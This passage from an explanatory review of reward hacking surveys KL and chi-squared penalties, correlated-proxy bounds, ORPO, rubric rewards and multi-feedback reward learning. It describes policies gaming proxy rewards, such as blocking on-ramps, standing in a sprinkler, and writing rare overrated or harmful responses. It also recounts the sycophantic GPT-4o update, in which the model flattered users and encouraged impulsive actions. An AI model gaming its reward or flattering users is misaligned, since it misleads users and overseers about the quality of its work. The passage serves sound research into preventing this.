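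The penalty also applies to good and bad departures alike. In the Lavaland example, the robot gets 10 for reaching the target and −1 per step. Its familiar route is five steps on dirt, worth 5. A new map offers two three-step shortcuts, one entirely on dirt and one that crosses a lava cell. The written reward gives lava a weight of zero, so both shortcuts score 7. If the reference policy takes each shortcut once in a thousand runs, the KL-penalised policy raises both probabilities by the same factor, so no value of β makes it favour the dirt shortcut over the lava one. At β = 1 it takes each in about 0.7% of runs, and at β = 0.1 it takes each about half the time.

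An IRD planner can do this. If the familiar route is worth 0 and the lava weight could be 0, −10 or +10, the dirt shortcut is worth 2 under every candidate reward, while the lava shortcut is worth 2, −8 or 12. The worst-case planner takes the dirt shortcut. It falls back on familiar behaviour only when the candidates give different values for the alternative. The KL penalty doesn't need a set of candidate rewards, so it works with any neural network reward model.

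### Hacking as a broken correlation

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) works out what kind of penalty would protect the true reward. Its starting point is similar to that of *Inverse Reward Design*, which Dragan also co-wrote. Designers have some range of behaviour in mind when they choose a proxy, and the proxy is a good guide within that range. In one example, a few autonomous cars drive among human drivers in a traffic simulator. The true reward is the negative of total commute time, and the proxy is average speed. Under ordinary human driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But a policy trained on the proxy learns to block the on-ramps, so the highway traffic moves fast while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

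A proxy is r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r, where r is greater than zero, across the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. Under this definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. This excludes cases like training on the negative of the true reward, which also ends badly but was never a reasonable proxy. It also excludes policies that are merely mediocre, and it allows the proxy to be arbitrarily wrong about behaviour that the reference policy never shows.

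The correlation leads to a guarantee. Measure both rewards as differences from the reference policy's average, in units of their standard deviation under the reference policy. If a new policy raises the proxy by g, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (g − √(1 − r²) × √χ²)

The chi-squared divergence χ² is the average of π(y)/π_ref(y) over responses from the new policy, minus 1. Under the reference policy, the quantity (proxy − r × true reward) has mean zero and variance 1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r². By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a change of policy can shift the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation under the reference policy times √χ². So g − r × (true gain) is at most √(1 − r²) × √χ², and rearranging gives the bound.

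Suppose r = 0.9 and the new policy writes only one kind of response, which made up a tenth of the reference policy's output. Then χ² is 9 and the penalty is 0.44 × 3, or about 1.3. If the proxy gain is 2, the true gain is at least 0.77 standard deviations. If that kind of response made up only a hundredth of the reference policy's output, the penalty would be about 4.3, and a proxy gain of 2 would no longer guarantee any true gain.

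The two divergences differ most for rare behaviour:

| Share of the reference policy's output | KL divergence | √χ² |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 | 3 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 32 |
| One in a million | 13.8 | 1,000 |

A reward model might be perfect except on one kind of response, of average quality, which the reference policy writes once in a million times and the reward model overrates by 10 standard deviations. With a KL weight of 0.1 in the same units, the optimal policy writes almost nothing else. The error lowers the correlation r between proxy and true reward only to 0.99995, so √(1 − r²) is 0.01. A policy that switched entirely to these responses would gain 10 on the proxy. The chi-squared penalty, √(1 − r²) times the square root of the chi-squared divergence, would be 0.01 × 1,000, or 10, which is just large enough to remove the incentive.

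However, the guarantee depends on knowing r. A sample of 10,000 responses from the reference policy would probably include none of the overrated ones, so a developer who measured the correlation on that sample would find r = 1 and set the penalty to zero. In practice, ordinary errors keep r well below 1, and the larger penalty they require also covers rare errors. At r = 0.9, the penalty for the switch would be about 436, for the same gain of 10.

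The bound can also be too cautious to be useful. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that for any r there are tasks in which some policy improves on the reference policy under both rewards but the bound never rises above zero. A developer who maximised the bound in such a task would get the reference policy back. The bound applies only to policies that do only things the reference policy might also do.

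### Experiments with the chi-squared penalty

The Berkeley researchers also changed what the divergence measures. RLHF compares the two policies' choices of action, but in a long task small changes in action can lead to very different situations. In a simulator of diabetes care, the proxy counts the cost of insulin. A policy trained on it gave slightly less insulin at each step, which kept its choices close to the reference policy's, but the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that in multi-step tasks practically no penalty on actions alone can guarantee an improvement in true reward. They therefore penalise divergence in the situations the policy encounters and the actions it takes in them. To estimate this divergence, they train a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. They call the method occupancy-regularised policy optimisation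 (ORPO).

For a chatbot that answers one prompt at a time, the two measures are identical, because the answer does not affect which prompt comes next. They differ when developers train a model over several turns of conversation or with tools.

The researchers tested five tasks. In the pandemic simulator, the policy sets lockdown levels and the proxy omits the political cost. In the tomato gridworld, a robot waters plants and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where every plant looks watered. The RLHF task uses a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs at the best penalty weight, and higher is better.

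| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

In the glucose experiment, the KL penalty on actions did no better than the reference policy, which shows the value of penalising unfamiliar situations. In RLHF, only the type of divergence changed, and the improvement was slight. Using either penalty recovered more than seven points, while replacing KL with chi-squared added 0.13, less than the standard deviation of 0.27 among the KL runs. The chi-squared runs varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.07.

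The researchers picked the best penalty weight by looking at the true reward, which a developer can't do, so a more useful finding is that the chi-squared penalty tended to work over a wider range of weights. They did not train a policy on the RLHF task's true reward because they found that, with enough optimization, the policy hacked that too. In any experiment that uses a gold reward model, a policy that scores well may therefore be exploiting the gold model's errors.

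### Planning for the worst correlated reward

ORPO still optimises a single proxy. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) instead consider every reward function whose correlation with the proxy is r under the reference policy, and look for the policy with the highest worst-case return across them. Like IRD, their method plans for the worst case, but it defines the set of possible rewards by a correlation rather than a posterior.

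The worst case has an exact formula. In standardised units, any reward in the set equals r × proxy + √(1 − r²) × N, where N is a quantity with variance 1 that is uncorrelated with the proxy under the reference policy. An adversary can choose N freely within those limits, and the most harmful choice gives

worst-case true gain = r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

The g² appears because some of the drift is toward responses that the proxy favours, and N cannot lower the true reward through that part. In the earlier example, with r = 0.9, χ² = 9 and g = 2, the worst case is a gain of 0.83, while ORPO's bound guarantees 0.77.

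This set requires no model of how the designer chose the proxy, but it is much broader than IRD's candidates and includes rewards that no person would hold. For tasks with a known list of features, Liu and colleagues restrict it to weighted sums of those features, with non-negative weights, which is close to IRD's form. The worst-case weights then show which features the policy is vulnerable on. They did not apply this version to RLHF, where the rewards are single scores from a language model.

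Their RLHF test used a proxy reward model with 70 million parameters and a true reward model with 8 billion. On the true reward, the reference policy scored 15.97, a policy trained on a reward ensemble 16.12, the worst-case method 16.32 and ORPO 16.51. ORPO scored highest, but the researchers had tuned it on the true reward and tuned the worst-case method without it. Under the worst reward with r = 0.4, where the reference policy scores zero by construction, ORPO scored −1.84 and the worst-case method −0.10. The worst-case method's policy was thus guaranteed to lose very little to the reference policy, but not to beat it.

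The study also found that ORPO gave too little training to the network that estimates the divergence, so the policy visited situations that the reference policy never reached. In the new pandemic runs, ORPO scored −12.84, below the reference policy's −12.01, which counts as reward hacking by the Berkeley definition. Training the network for longer raised the score to −11.06 but lowered the true reward in the traffic and tomato tasks.

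The developer still has to choose r. In the traffic and tomato tasks, values of about 0.3 to 0.4 gave the most robust policies. Policies trained with r = 0.9 relied too much on the proxy, and training the tomato robot with r = 0.1 made it so conservative that its true reward collapsed.

### Lowering the scores of unfamiliar responses

Limits on a whole distribution penalise unfamiliar responses whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, argue that this makes such limits too conservative, and they penalise individual responses instead. Their method, which is for best-of-n sampling, borrows from curiosity, a technique that encourages a reinforcement learning system to explore by rewarding it for reaching states that a predictor network cannot predict.

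One method trains a small second network to reproduce the internal representation of a response at one layer of the reward model. The second network trains on ordinary, unlabelled responses from the policy. It reproduces the representations of unusual responses poorly, so its error measures how unfamiliar a response is. The method subtracts a multiple of that error from the reward score and returns the response with the highest result. This takes about as much extra computation as scoring the response once more.

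The researchers used a language model with 3 billion parameters and up to 512 responses per question. The true reward was whether the final answer was correct, so the experiment needed no gold model. They trained the second network only on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, but also tested it on harder mathematics and on reasoning tasks outside mathematics. The table gives accuracy with 512 responses.

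| Response chosen by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Familiarity alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |
| Both | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the reward model alone peaked at 79.3% with fewer responses and then declined. The combined score peaked at 82.6% and had fallen by only 1.5 points at n = 512.

The most surprising result is in the middle row, where choosing the most typical response without looking at the reward beat the reward model on all three tests. Adding the reward model back helped only on GSM8K. On the other two tests, its scores were so poor that they mainly made the choices worse. Much of the method's benefit may therefore come from avoiding odd answers. In one case the researchers describe, the reward model's first choice out of 1,000 responses was long, wrong and missing the required answer format, and the penalty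 moved it to 996th place. They attribute the response's high unfamiliarity to the missing format.

Using a full-sized network as the predictor halved the reproduction error but slightly lowered accuracy, because this network could also reproduce the representations of unfamiliar responses. The choice of target affected accuracy more. Training the predictor to reproduce the output of a random network gave at most 74.9% accuracy at n = 512, compared with 81.0% for the reward model's own representation.

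Like the KL penalty, this method does not measure whether the reward is wrong. It would penalize an unusual solution whether or not it was correct. The experiments also cover only selection among responses from an unchanged model. A policy trained against the penalty could learn to write wrong answers that look typical, and the method would not catch them.

### When an accurate reward model permits a bad policy

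*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025) analyses when a reward model that is accurate on its training data can still lead to a bad policy. Lukas, who wrote the paper with Leon Lang, Joar Skalse and others, summarised it on the forum LessWrong.

The paper measures a policy's failure by its regret, the gap between its true reward and the best possible reward, scaled so that the worst policy has regret 1. It calls a training distribution safe if every reward model with average error below ε on that distribution leads to a policy with regret below some limit L. If the distribution gives every response some probability, a small enough ε always makes the distribution safe. But the permitted error is proportional to the probability of the rarest response. If that probability is one in a billion, the average error must stay below a billionth of the reward's range, and no realistic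 amount of training achieves that.

For any fixed error tolerance ε, many training distributions are unsafe. Suppose ε is 1%, and harmful answers in some unusual style make up 0.5% of the training data. Lukas gives the example of harmful answers with every space replaced by a cat emoji. A reward model can be exactly right about everything else and rate these answers just above the best refusal. Its average error is then about 0.5%, which is within the tolerance, but the policy that maximises its score always gives a harmful answer in that style. If there are at least 100 such styles with no answers in common, at least one must make up 1% of the data or less, so no choice of training data is safe.

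The KL penalty doesn't remove the problem. The paper proves that RLHF with the penalty is unsafe whenever every prompt has some bad response that the reference policy is sufficiently unlikely to write. If the reference policy writes a bad response with a probability of one in a billion, about 2.3 points of unearned reward are enough, at β = 0.1, for the trained policy to write it 90% of the time. The response appears in only about one in 500 million comparisons, so the training data would almost never expose the error. As the response gets rarer, the chance of noticing the error falls proportionally, but the unearned reward needed grows only logarithmically.

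This does not contradict the Berkeley guarantee, because a known correlation is a stronger assumption than a low training error. Correlation depends on squared errors, so a huge error on a rare response lowers it noticeably even when that error barely affects the average error or the predicted choices.

The worst-case analysis shows that a harmful reward model could fit the data, but it does not estimate how likely training is to produce one. Lukas expects real systems to do better than the worst case. The post calls the results weak evidence that current techniques are not mature enough for high-stakes use.

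### What pessimism can guarantee

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) gives a positive result for rewards with a simple structure, a weighted sum of d known features, as in IRD. All three researchers were also at Berkeley, and Zhu and Jiao had earlier written on pessimism with Stuart Russell. The paper compares two ways of using n human comparisons. The first fits the most likely weights and picks the response with the highest estimated reward. The second considers every set of weights reasonably consistent with the data and picks the policy with the highest worst-case average reward across those sets.

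In one constructed case with four possible responses, a policy that simply maximises the estimated reward stays at least 0.1 below the best reward on average, however large the number of comparisons, n, is. A rarely compared response can look best by luck, and the policy will then choose it. The pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as many comparisons halve it.

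The pessimistic policy resembles the whole-path planner in Lavaland, because its worst case is a single set of weights applied to the whole policy. It also needs a reference level. Suppose two responses have the features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them gives information about the second weight but none about the first, which affects both equally. Without a reference level, both responses look extremely uncertain because of a weight that can't change the choice between them. Subtracting one response's features from both fixes this. Zhu and colleagues recommend using the most common features in the data as the reference, much like the training-map average in IRD.

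A guarantee is possible here, but not in the analysis that Lukas describes, because the features are known. With a fixed list of features, comparisons of familiar responses also limit how wrong the reward can be about unfamiliar ones that combine the same features. Without such a list, a reward model can be wrong about a rare style of answer however much it has learned about others. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm may not be directly usable when the reward is a neural network. They suggest approximations, including InstructGPT's KL penalty, because it keeps the policy near responses that the data cover. On this view, the penalty is a rough form of pessimism that treats all unfamiliar responses as equally uncertain.

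*Online Learning with Off-Policy Feedback* (2022) describes earlier work in which pessimism was one of many rules with the best possible worst-case performance. Pessimism's particular strength is a guarantee relative to any chosen policy, which is tighter the better the data cover that policy. The 2023 guarantee has this form. If the comparisons cover the reference policy's ordinary responses well, the pessimistic policy does nearly as well as the best policy that keeps to such responses, but it may miss better responses that nobody has compared.

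## Combining several kinds of human feedback

The reward models described so far learn from comparisons, but people also show what they want by rewriting a chatbot's answers, clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down, giving ratings and stating rules. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) proposed a single model for all of these in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. Milli and Dragan had also worked on *Inverse Reward Design*, and the 2020 paper extends the earlier paper's treatment of written rewards to other kinds of feedback.

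### Feedback as a choice

Jeon and colleagues treat every piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, even if the person never saw a list. Someone who switches a robot off could have left it running, so switching it off is evidence that the robot was about to do something bad. The researchers use a rule, which they call the grounding, to link each option to some behaviour of the robot.

| Feedback | Options | Behaviour the choice stands for |
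|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two behaviours shown | The preferred one |
| Demonstration | Everything the person could have shown | The one shown |
| Improvement | The robot's behaviour and an improved version | The improved version |
| Switching off | Switch off or do nothing | Stopping at that moment and staying put |
| Instruction | Every instruction the person might have given | Any behaviour that fits the instruction |
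| Praise or punishment | Praise or punish | For praise, what the robot did; for punishment, what the person expected |
| Written reward | Every reward the designer could have written | What a robot with that reward does in the training environment |

If the true reward is r, the probability that the person chooses option c is

P(c | r) = e^(β × r(ψ(c))) / Σ e^(β × r(ψ(c′))), summing over all options c′

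Here ψ(c) is the behaviour that c stands for, and β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. Among all distributions in which the person's choices fall short of the best option by a given amount on average, the exponential form has the highest entropy, which means that it assumes the least beyond that average shortfall. A larger shortfall corresponds to a smaller β.

In a comparison of responses A and B with β = 1, the probability of choosing A is e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)), which equals 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))), the Bradley-Terry formula that RLHF uses. Standard RLHF is therefore a special case with one kind of feedback, one value of β and a single most probable reward instead of a posterior. The same choice rule gives the likelihood in IRD when applied to a written proxy.

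The inference depends on correctly guessing which options the person was choosing from. A robot that never moves obeys the instruction "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stay still would have said so. The model accounts for this by comparing the instruction with others the person could have given. People also tend to praise or punish a robot according to how its behavior compares with their expectations. If users judge answers the same way, a thumbs-down means that an answer was worse than the user expected, and a user who expects little may give a mediocre answer a thumbs-up.

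### Multiplying the evidence

When several pieces of feedback are independent given the reward, their probabilities multiply. Suppose a developer has two hypotheses about what users want from a chatbot. Under "length counts", every extra 100 words adds one point of reward. Under "accuracy counts", length makes no difference. An annotator compares two equally accurate answers and picks the one that is 100 words longer. A user then cuts 200 words from another answer without changing its accuracy, which amounts to choosing the shortened version over the original. With β = 1, "length counts" gives these choices probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.12, with a product of about 0.09. "Accuracy counts" gives each choice a probability of 0.5, with a product of 0.25, so the combined feedback favors "accuracy counts".

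| | Length counts | Accuracy counts |
|---|---|---|
| Before any feedback | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The longer answer wins the comparison | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| The user shortens an answer | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| After both | 0.26 | 0.74 |

The comparison alone raises the probability of "length counts" to 0.59, and the edit lowers it to 0.26. Three more comparisons in which the longer answer wins by the same margin would bring it back to just over a half.

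A developer could instead train one reward model on comparisons and another on edits, then add their scores with fixed weights. One would favour long answers and the other short ones, and the weights would determine which the combined score favoured. More comparisons would make the first model more accurate without changing its weight. A weighted sum makes more sense when the signals measure different things that people want, such as correctness and politeness. The weights then describe how people trade one against the other. This trade-off is part of the true reward, and a developer can get it wrong.

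The evidence approach also requires someone to choose β, which describes how reliable each kind of feedback is. Users who edit an answer probably feel strongly about it, which would justify a higher β for edits. If β is 2 for the edit, the final probability of "length counts" is 0.05, and if β is 0.5, it is 0.44. But a developer can estimate β by checking how often people contradict themselves. The same check can't determine the weights in a sum, because they describe how much each quality matters.

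Jeon and colleagues tested the combination on a planning problem for a robot arm, which had to balance efficiency against its distance from a person and from a table. They started with 1,371 candidate sets of weights. A proxy reward that worked in two training environments left many candidates that would have failed in two others. An improved path and then a comparison eliminated more, until every remaining candidate gave the right path in all four environments. They chose the feedback to fit known true weights and treated it as error-free, so each item ruled out candidates. The exercise shows that one kind of feedback can fill the gaps left by another, but it does not test the probabilities.

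They also ran gridworld experiments with simulated answers, in which demonstrations were most informative at first and comparisons were better later, for refining the reward estimate. RLHF too starts with demonstrations and then uses comparisons, but it trains only the language model on the demonstrations, so what they show about the reward is not used to train the reward model.

### Six kinds of feedback in simulation

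Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, tested the approach with neural-network reward models on ten simulated tasks, mostly walking robots and driving. They generated six kinds of feedback by program:

- ratings from 1 to 10
- comparisons
- demonstrations by a well-trained policy
- corrections, in which that policy redoes a stretch of behaviour and does better
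- descriptions, which give a score to a whole group of similar situations and actions
- comparisons between two such groups

For each kind of feedback, the researchers trained a network on 10,000 examples. They fitted ratings and descriptions directly as numbers and converted the other kinds into comparisons. A correction became a pair in which the new version is preferred to the old one, like the edit in the example above. A demonstration became a pair in which the expert's behaviour is preferred to random behaviour.

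Comparisons had no special advantage over other kinds of feedback. Descriptions and comparisons of descriptions generally gave the best policies, though people would find them hard to provide. Demonstrations were best for a simulated swimmer. When the researchers added errors to the feedback, the rewards learned from descriptions degraded less than those learned from ratings or comparisons.

Metz and colleagues combined the six kinds of feedback by training a separate reward model on each and averaging the predictions, rather than by multiplying likelihoods. In one version, they gave more weight to the models that were more certain, which resembles Bayes' rule. Given two independent estimates of a reward, 2 with a variance of 1 and 6 with a variance of 4, Bayes' rule with normally distributed errors yields 2.8, because the first estimate is four times as precise. This weighting works only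 if the variances are right, and the researchers suspected that theirs were not.

Combining all six kinds of feedback matched the best single kind for a running robot, but for a two-legged walker it did no better than the average single kind. Early experiments suggested that a few well-chosen kinds would beat all six together. The study left language models to future work, so its results are evidence that corrections and ratings can train a reward, but not that combining them improves a chatbot.

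### Separate scores for separate qualities

Research on language models has mostly scored each quality separately instead and combined the scores in a weighted sum. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) is an early example. Annotators marked errors in a model's answers to factual questions. The researchers trained one reward model to detect irrelevant or repetitive parts of sentences, another to detect sentences with wrong or unverifiable facts, and a third to score the completeness of the whole answer. They gave the three models weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3, respectively.

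The annotators also compared whole answers, which took the same six minutes per question. In a human evaluation on 200 questions, they preferred answers from the model trained on separate scores 30.5% of the time, preferred answers from ordinary RLHF 24.5% of the time, and rated the rest as ties. The advantage in overall quality is modest, though the separate scores also led to fewer errors of each type.

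Raising the relevance weight from 0.2 to 0.4, with the others fixed, made answers about a third shorter and lowered the share of sentences that the factual reward model rated correct from 86% to 76%. Wu and colleagues see this as a benefit, since a developer can adjust the model for different users. But the annotators' marks show only which parts of an answer contain errors. The researchers decided how much each error matters, and the model is trained as if their weights were exactly right, just as the reckless robot acts as if Alice's stated reward were exactly right.

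A quality's influence on the total reward also depends on how often it is scored. The relevance model gives +1 or −1 to each part of a sentence, while the factual model gives +1 or −1 to each whole sentence. A faultless answer with four sentences of two parts each therefore gets 8 × 0.3 = 2.4 for relevance and 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 for facts, although facts have the larger weight.

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI instead fitted the weights to data. They broke a safety policy down into simple statements about a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language". A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true. The total reward is the score of an ordinary reward model trained on helpfulness, plus a weighted sum of about 20 of these probabilities.

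To find the weights, the researchers generated four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts, from ideal to unacceptable. Because the policy itself says how these should rank, no person had to compare them. For each pair in which response a should beat response b, the fitting procedure minimises

max(0, 1 + R(b) − R(a))

where R is the total reward. The term is zero once a leads by at least one point. The weights thus depend on evidence about the desired ranking and on what the helpfulness model already rewards. This is closer to inference than hand-set weights are, but it yields a single set of weights with no measure of uncertainty, and the evidence is a written policy that the procedure treats as correct.

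The table gives the results of a human evaluation, in which the last column is the harmonic mean of the other two.

| Training | Safe responses | Safe requests not refused | Combined (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety data | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The rules gave a better balance than human safety data, but the combined score was only 1.3 points above that of a model trained only on helpfulness, with no safety training. The difference between these two models was clearer on unsafe prompts from a public collection of chats, where the helpfulness-only model responded safely 69% of the time and the model with rule-based rewards did so 96% of the time.

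The comparison model with human safety data came closer to the approach that Jeon and colleagues recommend. Annotators rated four responses from 1 to 7 and supplied an ideal one, and the researchers turned these into comparisons for a single reward model. At first the resulting model refused every safe request in the test, because the data contained too few low-rated refusals of safe requests. Pooling different kinds of feedback into one estimate therefore doesn't help when they all lack the same information.

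### Rubrics

Since 2025, many researchers have replaced a fixed set of qualities with a rubric, a checklist written for each prompt. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria per question from a reference answer. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with GRPO, using rewards based on a second model's judgments of its responses. In one version, the reward is the weighted share of criteria that a response meets, with hand-set weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding known pitfalls. In the other, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one overall score.

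On part of HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, a policy trained on the judge's overall score with generated rubrics reached 35.9%. Rubrics written by people did about as well, at 34.8%. Without a rubric, the policy reached 31.7% when the judge saw a reference answer and 23.9% when it did not. The overall score generally beat the weighted sum, and Gunjal and colleagues describe fixed weights as more transparent but brittle. Letting the judge weigh the criteria avoids choosing numbers, but the judge then makes the trade-offs in a way nobody can inspect.

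A sum also lets a response make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easy ones, which *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies as inviting reward hacking. Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain has one essential criterion (advise emergency care), two important ones and three optional ones. Their weights, as given above, total 3.3. A response that meets everything except the essential criterion scores 2.3 / 3.3, or 0.70. A response that advises emergency care and meets one important criterion scores 1.7 / 3.3, or 0.52.

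*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) addresses this with a gate that sets the reward to zero if a response fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more. In the example, the first response drops to zero. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains agents to use tools safely, gives a penalty score to any dimension in which the agent breaks a strict rule. It then adds the dimension scores using fixed weights between 0 and 3, which its developers chose by comparing training runs. Both methods prevent the trade-off that the sum allowed, but a person or a model still has to label the criteria that cannot be traded off.

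*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) describes the method closest to inference. Suppose one criterion is that a response names the right drug and another is that it explains the dose. Explaining the dose means little if the drug is wrong, but a plain sum of the scores still gives credit for it. The method builds a graph of such dependencies, treats the judge's scores as observations, and computes the probability that each criterion is actually met. The reward is the sum of the criteria's weights, each multiplied by its probability. Unlike IRD, which infers what a person wants, this method starts with fixed weights for what people want and infers only what a response contains.

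Rubrics can also supplement rewards from answers that a program checks. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that combining checked answers for closed problems with rubrics for open questions did better than using either alone.

### Why equal weights have unequal effects

Judges often score a response on a criterion by their confidence that the response meets it, expressed as the logarithm of the odds of "yes" against "no". *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a criterion's gain as the average score of responses that meet it minus the average score of those that don't. A criterion's real influence is its weight times its gain. For a 7-billion-parameter judge on one dataset, gains averaged 22 with a standard deviation of about 9. With equal weights, one criterion with a gain of 31 therefore has more influence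 than two criteria with gains of 13 combined.

Rescaling the scores so that every criterion has the same gain made the reward less accurate when Fan and colleagues tried it, even though they used the correct labels, which a developer would not normally have. The share of response groups that the reward ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on that dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. One cause is that dividing by a small gain magnifies the noise in the criterion's scores.

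The result makes sense if scores are evidence, because a judge's scores differ most where it can easily tell whether a response meets a criterion. The unequal gains therefore give more influence to reliable judgements, as a higher β would. But a judge can be confident about an unimportant criterion, and the imbalance still caused errors. The original scores ranked 99.0% of pairs correctly when the imbalance favoured the better response and 86.4% when it favoured the worse one. The researchers' method keeps the information about confidence but caps how far any one criterion can separate two responses. It ranked responses better than the other methods they compared, and a policy trained with it scored best on a writing test.

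Correlation between rewards also changes how much each one counts. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, study training that puts rewards on a common scale and adds them with fixed weights. If two rewards rise and fall together, the sum counts what they share twice. In their experiments on using software tools, the rewards for format, length and structure were zero whenever accuracy was not positive, so all four moved together. The overlap accounted for 57% of the variance of a plain sum of the four.

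They removed the overlap before adding, with a transformation called whitening. Two rewards with weights a and b, where a is the larger, then get a surprising result if their correlation exceeds

2ab / (a² + b²)

Whitening two rewards makes the smaller weight negative when their correlation is above a threshold. With weights of 1.0 for correct mathematics and 0.3 for correct format, the threshold is 0.55. In one run the correlation was about 0.98, which changed the weights to 2.94 and −2.01, and the format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 as the policy learned to break the format. On the tool tasks with three or four rewards, the complete method raised the average training reward by almost 4%, but accuracy on held-out tasks did not improve. The method also changes how the rewards are put on a common scale, and the researchers did not test the two changes separately in those runs, so the gain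 may not come from whitening.

The same problem affects the evidence approach of Jeon and colleagues. Multiplying likelihoods assumes that each piece of feedback is independent given the reward, so if a user's rating and thumbs-up reflect the same passing mood, the product counts it twice. The correlation between two scores doesn't show whether they agree because both are right or because they share an error.

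*JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to evaluate other models' answers with four rewards, for the correct verdict, the quality of discussion, efficiency and format, and adjusts the rewards' weights during training. Each reward has a target, and its weight rises while the average score is below the target and falls, more slowly than it rose, once the score is above it. This keeps training from focusing on format, which the model learns early, and it worked better than fixed weights. However, the weights depend on how hard each goal is to reach rather than how much people value it, and developers have to choose the targets and limits instead of the weights.

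### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

Developers also train released models on several rewards at once, as Google did with Gemma 3. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how such a mix went wrong. OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT with reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers, and says the relative weights of these signals shape the models' behaviour.

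On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's system prompt on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also believes that clicks can favour agreeable answers. This early assessment did not come from an experiment that isolated the effect of the clicks.

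Tests before release did not catch the problem. Automated evaluations looked good, but none measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the update liked it, but that trial relied partly on thumbs-up rates, so it shared the bias of the new reward. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, based on the user results.

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later added tests for sycophancy and said that behaviour problems would block releases in future.

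Treating the clicks as evidence about a single reward would not by itself have prevented this. Suppose a developer considers clicks unreliable, sets β to 0.1, and compares the hypothesis that agreeable answers are worth one point more to users with the hypothesis that agreeableness makes no difference. If users favour the agreeable answer 60% of the time, 1,000 choices make the first hypothesis about 6,000 times as probable as the second. A low β allows for random mistakes, which average out, but not for a steady preference for flattery that users might regret later. In a weighted sum, the weight on clicks at least stays the same however many arrive.

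The model would need to treat a click as evidence of how the user felt at that moment and use other evidence, such as what the user thinks a month later, to connect that feeling to the true reward. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person may infer a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand.

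## Asking people when the goal is uncertain

The methods described so far learn from whatever feedback people give. A system that tracks its uncertainty can also ask for the feedback it lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested using the IRD posterior to guide these questions. By asking, a robot can avoid the lava without also avoiding the pot of gold.

### Questions for the reward designer

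In active inverse reward design, Mindermann and colleagues replaced the single written reward with a series of multiple-choice questions. The robot offers Alice a few reward functions, and she picks the one that leads to the best behaviour in the training environment. The robot updates its posterior with the IRD rule and chooses the next question.

Their example is an assistant that shops for flights. Alice likes cheap flights but would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. Suppose three flights are on offer.

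| Flight | Price | Layover | Overnight | Total cost to Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6 | Yes | Yes | 14 |
| B | $7 | No | Yes | 10 |
| C | $8 | Yes | No | 13 |

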